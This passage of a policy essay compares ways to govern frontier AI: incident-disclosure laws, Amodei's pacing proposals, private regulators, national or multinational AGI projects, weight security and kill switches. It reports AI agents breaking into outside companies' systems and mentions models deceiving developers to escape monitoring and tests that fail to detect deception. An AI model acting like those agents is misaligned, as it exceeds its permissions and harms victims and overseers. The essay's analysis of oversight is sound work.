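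| Google: three companies | May | — | — | 18 September | Google, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then made its announcement within about a day. A legal deadline that ran from discovery would hardly have sped up the announcement, since most of the delay came before OpenAI knew.

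Google's case looks worse for voluntary disclosure, because Google announced the break-ins roughly four months after they happened, and only after a newspaper asked. How bad this is depends on when Google found out. Its managers may have known in May and kept the break-ins secret all summer, or they may have discovered them in September while checking old records and disclosed them quickly.

Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and published them nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. KTVU also lists a break-in by Meta's Muse model under 5 August, but does not say whether the attack happened or was announced on that date.

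Delays like these can have innocent causes. Staff who believe a test is sealed off from the internet will mistake a real break-in for a success inside a simulation. Victims may want to repair their systems before anyone publishes details of the break-in. It can also be hard to tell whose agents were responsible. In late September, the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

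Even on the most charitable reading, the known break-ins show a weakness in laws that only set a deadline for reporting. If the deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, a developer that never checks its logs has nothing to report. A better law would also require companies to record what their agents do, search those records regularly, and state how long each incident went unnoticed. Nobody outside the companies can say how many other break-ins there were, because the known ones are only those that a developer, a victim or an outside researcher chose to reveal.

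### What the laws compel

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Every covered developer, large or not, must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model.

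The public does not see those summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. But the law usefully limits secrecy in the documents a developer publishes. The developer may black out parts to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The public can then know that something is being withheld, even without seeing it. The developer must also keep the full text for five years.

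The incident rule in SB 53 is narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers loss of control or theft of a model if it causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at a software company may not qualify if nobody is hurt. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The law does not authorise officials to test or stop a model.

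New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that they occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, meaning duties to disclose safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents.

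The EU's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers over the models it covers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must also evaluate the model, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, gives them five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a company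 can still use a withdrawn model outside Europe.

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but Congress has several bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one of them, the FRONTIER Act. Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced it in June, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

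This bill could be stronger than any of the state laws because it covers internal use. But the emergency power belongs to a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss, so it would do little against the secret partnership between company and president that Kokotajlo fears. The wording also makes the power hard to use. An official who read about the Hugging Face attack in July might have wanted OpenAI to stop testing for a month, but would have struggled to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

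Other proposals would fill some of these gaps. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement, even if no one has been injured. Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and has won a seat in Congress, proposes safety standards that outsiders verify, with fines for companies that break them.

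### Amodei's proposals, June to November

Amodei has asked for more regulation with each of his three policy essays in 2026. In the June essay he explains that he used to favour transparency laws alone because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks that reason no longer holds after the model Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

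He modelled his proposed regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified outside body would test advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. To prevent abuse, this power would cover only those four dangers and come with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

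Anthropic published a fuller framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside the essay. Its rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. Each developer would publish regular risk reports and hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of them. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and grow with repeated violations. The main sanction would still target deployment, so it would be a weaker threat to a developer that kept its best model to itself.

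The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that by September Amodei wanted to slow AI development because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. He also wanted developers in democracies to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with China. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

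Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, turns this into an outline for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the five principles in some detail:

1. A developer assesses the risks when it starts to train a new frontier model and when it starts to use one internally, as well as at release. It publishes serious incidents that its models cause.
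2. A government agency or an outside body with government approval tests models and audits developers. If the risk to society is unacceptable, officials can block release, training or internal use under a defined procedure.
3. Embedded evaluators check independently what the company's safety measures are and how it carries them out.
4. A developer waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
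5. A model that reaches a set level of ability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or officials can stop its training or deployment.

The second and fifth principles close the gap left in June because they cover models that never go on sale. The most novel idea is the waiting period, during which people would study a new model before it helped to design another. It targets full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Amodei says today's systems cannot do this but may be able to soon.

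If the rule makes every generation wait 90 days before it can work on the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, however fast the machines work. A 60-day wait allows about six. Anthropic is now trying a voluntary 14-day wait, which would allow 26, though the new model may still do safety and security research during that time. The rule would hardly matter while each generation takes many months to build, but it would matter a great deal if AI cut that time to weeks.

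It would limit the number of steps but not their size. Regulators would also have to decide when a stream of small updates adds up to a "much more capable" model, the same difficulty Dean Ball sees in rules about models. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, objects that the waits are too short. He says in a Common Dreams report (2026) that nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically from its present rate.

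Others will worry that these waits could let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to four to six months, which could use up most of that lead if all work stopped. But people and older models could keep working, so the loss should be smaller. Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips.

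Some of the evidence for acting soon came from inspection. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, review its internal data and interview its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November METR estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the change. Outsiders could not have established this from released products alone. They know it because Anthropic agreed to the review, which a company with more to hide could have refused.

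Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and may delay it further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the full internal deployment of one. Amodei presents these measures as first steps towards obeying the law he wants. Companies' leads over their rivals are so short that one waiting 60 to 90 days alone would usually expect to lose its place, so he has good reason to want the rule to bind every company.

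### Licensed private regulators

Dean Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. He proposes that the government license and oversee several private bodies, which would set standards and check that developers meet them. These bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that passed the checks would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misused their models.

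Competition among regulators could produce better inspection methods than an agency would. It could also reward the most lenient regulator, since companies choose who judges them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. He also thinks an intermediary could help rival companies share safety information, since sharing it directly may break antitrust law.

As introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence if someone sued over personal injury or property damage.

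Amodei's June proposal also allows private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, so the two men agree on more than it first appears. They disagree about compulsion and lawsuits. Under Amodei's scheme, testing is mandatory, and developers who obey the rules can still be sued. In November he wrote that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

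Ball's bargain could attract many developers of ordinary products, because lawsuits from millions of users could be expensive. It works less well for a leading project that keeps its best model to itself. Few users could misuse that model, so the company gains little from protection against misuse claims and has little reason to join the scheme. His plan to cover internal models therefore depends on companies having enough other business to want the protection.

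### Capture, paperwork and delay

Critics of these proposals suspect that established companies will use them to keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation lets developers with large legal teams write the rules and shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also complains that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

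The financial thresholds in Anthropic's framework address part of this, since a small start-up would fall below them. The June essay also proposed limits on officials. Having no defined procedure may be worse, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic about foreign users that same month suggests. A statute that required grounds and evidence and gave a right of appeal would restrain officials more.

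Anthropic's lobbying is harder to explain away. In October the press obtained a confidential draft bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included sensible policies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that this is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported and that it would also override some state laws. He agrees with much of the November essay but predicts that the company will keep opposing strong bills. He suggests testing this by drafting the law Amodei describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it.

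Amodei has promised to prioritise such legislation and says federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. Until a bill exists, his essays are better evidence of what a good law might contain than of what his company will accept.

A law can also produce documents without changing conduct. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify them so that a determined company could not game them. He points out that Anthropic already wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. Anthropic's voluntary reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," a line the blogger Brittney Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

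He proposes embedded evaluators, because someone inside the company can compare a report with what staff actually do. But thezvi says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A legal right of entry would help evaluators get access, but it would not solve the deeper problem that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise in the Common Dreams report. If scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, an honest inspector may approve a dangerous one, and the company can then continue with official approval.

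This objection is strongest against a system that permits whatever passes its tests. It is weaker against incident reports and published safety cases, because these give other people material to argue that a technology is unsafe, rather than certifying that it is safe.

Legislation is also moving slowly. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 while a Republican remains in the White House, and AP reports no consensus on which ideas could reach a final law or whether it should override state rules. Amodei admitted in June that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. The FRONTIER Act, introduced that month, has not become law.

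He proposes that companies agree on voluntary standards while the law catches up, though he accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. State laws are quicker to pass, and a federal statute could leave the details to an agency, as the extendable waiting period does. Ball's private regulators could revise their standards faster still. Each of these shortcuts moves decisions further from elected legislators. They would then need regular reports from the agency or private regulator to know how it was using the authority they gave it.

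## The case for a single government project

Supporters of centralisation want to merge a country's most advanced AI development into one project, with the government in charge. They doubt that a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous training run, which Amodei wants, could act quickly enough, or that private owners should have this technology at all. Some would nationalise the companies, while others would keep them as contractors.

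Supporters of a single government project give different reasons for it. The security argument is that only a state can protect model weights from foreign spies and keep the country ahead of China. The democratic argument is that nobody elected the owners of AI companies to hold so much power. A military laboratory that never leaked would satisfy the security argument even if voters knew nothing about it, but they would then have no more control over it than over a company.

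### The security argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* on the race to AGI, he predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He offers this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks the alternatives are worse. Like Bostrom, he compares the period of fastest progress to a war and doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up. For example, officials might have to decide whether to delay a training run over ambiguous safety results while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the weights.

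In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, officially recommended a similar idea. It urged Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI (Chessen and Martell, 2025, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*). The Commission had in mind long government contracts with AI and cloud companies, rather than the government buying them.

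For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how such a project could work and interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and staff of AI companies. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. A company might lose the race at the last moment, they write, if Chinese spies noticed that it was close to superintelligence, copied what they needed, quietly sabotaged its work, and gave the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish.

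Much of the report's evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and parts of the published version are blacked out, so readers cannot check it properly. The public cases it cites, such as that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, show that theft happens, but not that every company has been a victim.

### What a thief would take

Aschenbrenner distinguishes model weights from algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that make training work. According to *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, anyone who copies the weights avoids the cost of developing the model and can remove its safeguards. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research on its own. A country far behind could run many copies of it and start its own intelligence explosion, and both sides would then have a reason to skip safety work.

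Algorithmic secrets matter earlier, because researchers discover them years before anyone trains an AGI. Aschenbrenner estimates that stealing them could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten times larger. They are harder to guard than a file, since an employee can remember them and explain the important parts in an hour. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets in 2024, although only dozens needed the details of any particular discovery.

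RAND, an American research institute, published a scale in 2024 for judging how well a developer protects its weights. Security at each level should usually stop the attackers listed beside it, as well as weaker ones.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
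| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's level 5 is meant to withstand an attack by about 1,000 skilled people who may spend years and up to $1 billion on it. *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights* puts most developers at level 2 or 3 and estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. Google DeepMind uses a different scale, from 0 to 4, and Aschenbrenner reported in 2024 that the company placed itself at 0. Companies may have improved since these assessments, but they have good reason not to publish the details of their defences, so outsiders cannot easily tell which level any of them meets now.

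### What a government site would add

A government can vet employees before giving them security clearances, keep checking them afterwards, and imprison them for leaking. A company can dismiss or sue a leaker but has none of these powers itself. Aschenbrenner also proposes that researchers work in rooms built to keep out listening devices, and that data centres have guards and no connection to outside networks (an air gap).

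Staff would work in compartments, so that each person learned only what their task required. Running code would require approval from several people, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would regularly attack the site to find its weaknesses.

A security specialist told Aschenbrenner that if China made stealing AGI weights its top priority, it could probably succeed even against a company that had rushed to improve its defences. The specialist thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent. This is one person's estimate, and governments have also failed badly at security. Aschenbrenner himself lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the American government and the infiltration of an air-gapped atomic weapons programme.

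These measures would weaken oversight as well as slow research. Customers cannot use a model online if its computers are cut off from the internet, so the public would see less of what the best systems can do. Compartments also leave fewer people able to notice that something is wrong. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow all research, including safety research. Aschenbrenner replies that a country gains more from research at 90 per cent of full speed than from research that its rivals immediately steal.

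The evidence supports government help with security more strongly than government ownership. *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights* recommends a partnership between the government and the companies. Officials could give staff security clearances, test defences and guard data centres while the companies kept employing the researchers.

### Information that is "born secret"

In the United States, information normally becomes classified when an official decides to classify it, and the rules cover information that the government owns or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement go further, treating all data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons as secret unless officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On a broad reading, a physicist who had never worked for the government could break the law by publishing a bomb design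 they had invented at home.

The government tested this power in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. Other publications then printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine is compatible with free speech.

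Ordinary classification would cover work at a government AGI project's own laboratories, but the government might still want a law like this to control research elsewhere. Suppose Congress declared all data on the design and training of advanced AI born secret. A student who found a cheaper training method would need permission to publish it. A scientist who discovered that a common safety test fails to detect deception might also need permission, since explaining the failure could mean explaining how the model works. Legislators without clearances could not use either discovery in a debate.

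Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from reports on the agents' behaviour by OpenAI and independent researchers. Under a broad secrecy law, officials could have kept those reports secret. A narrower law might cover only weights and particular training methods, leaving incidents, test scores and the chain of command public. But officials would still decide what the law covered, based on material the public could not see. The law would also be harder to enforce than its atomic counterpart, because bomb-makers need rare materials, while researchers around the world have published AI's basic methods for years.

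### The argument against unelected owners

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to take AI from its owners because he thinks they have too much power over everyone else. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, October 2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. He wrote that people outside the companies can't tell whether those inside are building a machine that could cause human extinction or committing fraud by exaggerating what it can do.

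Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he replied that the owners should get nothing, whereas France made large payments when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He regards this as a "sovereignty question" about whether the people or the owners rule.

His earlier essay, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, explained how the government might do it. He expected the AI boom to collapse and the companies to seek public money on the grounds that national security depends on them. The government could accept that claim and invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct parts of the economy for defence. Under the Act, it could set contract prices so low that the owners kept almost nothing, and the military could take over running the data centres.

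Ackerman concedes that the Act may not allow outright nationalisation. In the *Youngstown* case of 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and the next year Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman wants Congress to restore that power. He would also pressure the Supreme Court to abandon the *Youngstown* precedent by threatening to add justices.

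This plan would strengthen the government against the companies by weakening the courts that restrain a president. It would help citizens only if the president did what citizens wanted. Confiscation without payment also conflicts with the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. That compensation would be enormous, since investors briefly valued Anthropic alone at more than $2 trillion when it listed its shares.

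The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders support nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if markets reject them. They point out that the founders of both companies distrusted corporate AI and promised to serve humanity, then gave in to the same commercial incentives (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, 2026). Markets have not rejected Anthropic, whose share sale in November raised a record sum.

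Others on the left doubt that public ownership would change much. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers want AI to make labour cheaper and concentrate power, and that nationalising it would not change this. A state-owned laboratory could go on building the same systems for the same customers. Voters would need some way to change its instructions, which public ownership does not automatically provide.

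### Seven safety features

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for running a national project, though Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether one should exist. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, so her proposals are informed opinion, and no AI project has yet tried them as a whole.

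She sets three priorities. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people. It should remain able to abandon the race if the answer is discouraging. It should also plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence and leave other countries their sovereignty. She then proposes seven safety features:

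1. **Information escalation.** Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings travel through a channel like CRITIC, the government's emergency intelligence system, which in its first year cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff who disagree with a decision can take their case to a panel through a representative and remain anonymous.
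2. **Pause protocols.** Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run at once, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people. The president can also order a halt. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, teams must present a safety case to the project's board.
3. **Board oversight.** Congress creates a civilian board of technical experts and gives it binding authority to approve or reject such steps. The most consequential decisions need more than a simple majority.
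4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** Internal auditors check whether the safety work is effective. A separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing a risk are not also the ones measuring it.
5. **A geopolitics division.** Its staff follow rival projects and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, threats of war or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
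6. **A verification project.** Scientists outside the most secret part of the programme develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI, perhaps through controls built into chips.
7. **An automated research plan.** The board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out research, and supervision increases as they speed the work up.

Giving even junior staff the power to stop a run at once has precedents outside AI. Toyota, for example, lets any worker on a production line stop it by pulling a cord. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could misuse this power, which is why long pauses need senior approval. She also expects long pauses to be necessary, because developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing case that the models are safe.

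Like the single company that Bostrom considers, a government project could pause without losing ground to a domestic rival, but foreign competitors would still pressure it to continue.

### Who could say no to a president

Harris and Harris use nuclear command as a model for an AI project's chain of command. Nuclear planners have long had to balance the need for fast decisions against the danger that someone acts without authority. In some circumstances they let commanders below the president order a launch, with extra checks. An AI project could likewise list the urgent decisions that a small team may make and send the rest to someone with more democratic accountability.

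The other controls on nuclear weapons are difficult to copy for AI, because a nuclear crew has few choices beyond where to aim and whether to launch, while a person can ask an AI system for almost anything. Harris and Harris want a way to validate instructions before the most dangerous models receive them, but they do not know how it should work. They also leave open how many people must approve a major decision and how elected representatives would keep control. More usefully, they recommend that overseers speak directly to researchers, because some companies' policy teams filter what officials hear. They would also stop anyone from consulting a highly persuasive system alone.

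Even a perfect copy of the controls on nuclear weapons would do little to restrain a president. Two officers must act together to launch a land-based American missile, but the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and no other official has the right to veto a lawful order.

The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could refuse to let the project train a new model or use one internally, whatever the president wanted. But she limits the board to technical safety and leaves decisions about strategic uses to others. If a model reliably did what it was told, the board could find it safe even though the president planned to use it to spy on political opponents. She says the danger of concentrated power deserves serious attention but is beyond the scope of her report.

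The board might not stay independent either. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members much like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner whose term had not ended.

Congress could refuse to fund the project or pass a law restricting it, and courts could rule a particular use illegal. Both would need to know what the project was doing, and a president could veto the law. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm the project's main officials, and he trusts the institutions that have restrained American governments for centuries, including generals who refuse illegal orders. Yet he warns that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. As Bostrom warned, automation could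 also free a president from needing other people's help.

### Trust, China and control without ownership

Chessen and Martell think a secret, military project would make people distrust AI. They cite nuclear power, which they think lost public support partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. They would prefer an open, civilian-led programme like Apollo. Apollo was as ambitious as the Manhattan Project despite its openness, since each used about 0.4 per cent of US annual output, equivalent to $100 billion today.

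Defenders of a national project can reply that it need not hide everything. Harris and Harris want the government to commit publicly to as much transparency and democratic oversight as possible, partly because this would attract allies that China could not. Chessen and Martell want to protect expensive models from theft, so both sides agree that some secrecy is necessary but disagree about how much. Publishing the project's budget, leaders, rules and accidents would answer much of the objection.

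The worry that centralisation would make China race faster is harder to answer. Chessen and Martell expect a Manhattan-style project to encourage a militarised race that America might lose, because China is good at building power stations and other infrastructure on a huge scale. Harris and Harris accept that the project would provoke China. Everyone they consulted agreed that its energy use would make it impossible to hide. They expect China to speed up its own work and perhaps to delay deliveries of transformers and other equipment that American data centres need.

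They reply that China is already racing about as hard as it can. As evidence they cite a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. At the exchange rate they give, it is worth about $137 billion, which is a better guide to how many foreign chips the money could buy. At either value, the investment shows that China takes AI seriously, but not that it couldn't do more if Washington started what looks like a weapons programme.

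Another objection is that the government can control military uses of AI without running the laboratories. Private companies generate electricity and build jet engines, and armed forces depend on both. State secrecy mostly covers the last steps, in which contractors turn ordinary components into a weapon. If AI models are like electricity, the government can buy access and guard its own applications. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would itself be the weapon, so a thief who copied the weights would have most of what mattered. Which comparison is better depends on how much work it takes to adapt a finished model for military use.

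The government has many ways to influence developers short of taking them over. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists shareholdings, subsidies, contracts, export controls and the allocation of computing power, and argues that nationalisation in this looser sense has already begun. The stake under discussion in OpenAI is reportedly 5 per cent. A non-voting stake would earn money for the public but give it no control, whereas export controls can abruptly stop a company from serving its customers.

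So far American policy has followed this looser pattern. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that by May 2026 many of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts had proved accurate or were on course, but the companies had not merged and Congress had not spent trillions on a project. Some of his deadlines run to 2028, so he may yet be right. But AI has advanced roughly as he expected, and the government has not concluded that it must take over development.

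### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 tested how much control the government had over a developer it did not own. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act.

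Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages military contractors from dealing with it. Within a day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. Neither ruling finally settled how far the government may go.

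The dispute alarmed the industry. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported that Altman had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he did not think this very likely on the current trajectory.

In those first weeks the government could punish Anthropic and find another supplier, but it could not make the company agree. This weakens the security case for ownership, because the armed forces could still get advanced AI. The episode also complicates the democratic argument. An unelected company had limited what an elected government could do, which is what Ackerman objects to, but it did so to prevent uses that many citizens would fear. If the work had been done in a state laboratory, no outside supplier could have refused. Congress could take the decision away from both the company and the president, without owning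 a laboratory, by passing a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

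## The case for a project shared by several democracies

Supporters of a project shared by several democracies want other governments to be able to refuse a leader's demands, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's. If nine countries jointly funded and controlled a project, a leader who wanted to misuse it would have to persuade or overcome the other eight governments.

### Why partners would demand checks

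In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to be safer than one democracy alone. The first is that each government fears a partner will use the AI to dominate it, so it will insist on checks before it joins. A government working alone has no partner to fear, and the officials who would write its checks answer to the leader those checks should restrain.

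His second reason is that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats. A national project is at risk if its one leader does, while a coalition that decides by majority is at risk only if most of its leaders do. Suppose, for illustration, that each leader has a one in ten chance of wanting autocratic power. The risk for a national project is then one in ten. In a coalition of nine with equal votes, at least five such leaders would have to hold office at once, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand if each leader's chance is independent of the others'.

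In practice, the members' chances of coming under authoritarian leaders would not be independent, because authoritarian movements spread across borders. The votes may not be equal either. MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52 per cent of them, and a member with more than half can decide alone anything that needs only a simple majority. On those decisions, the coalition is only as safe as that member's leader.

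Checks based on mutual suspicion hold up better against this problem, because members agree on them before joining. But they protect only the people the members worry about. Each government would guard against domination by the others, and all nine might still willingly share a tool for watching their own citizens.

### MacAskill's design

MacAskill calls his note a work in progress that he does not plan to develop further. He expects many of the details to be wrong and includes them to give others something concrete to criticise. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has grown more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI pursue the goals they intend.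 He still tentatively prefers a shared project to the other feasible options.

The design works as follows:

1. A few democracies form a bloc, which strengthens their bargaining position, and then make a deal with the United States. The founders are the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan is not a founder, despite its chip factories, because MacAskill wants China to be able to join later.
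2. Members invest and receive equity. The United States holds 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Later members, including companies, can buy 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent goes to countries that keep the project's rules, half of it in equal parts and half by population. Only countries can vote.
3. Members stop training frontier models elsewhere. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ computing operations. Anyone who wants to exceed it needs the project's approval, and must let inspectors check that the new model will not be able to automate much AI research.
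4. The project hires one or more existing companies and pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. In return he wants a lead long enough for the project to stop and start as it needs to.
5. Half the computing power is in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches that shut the data centres down. The project encrypts the model weights, and each founder holds a part.
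6. Countries outside the project are "in good standing" if they do not train frontier models without permission or attack members. They receive some of the profits, access to certain models, trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries lose all AI-related trade.

The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In its paper on world government, Forethought explains that people will design such an institution better once they have had more time to think and have AI to help them.

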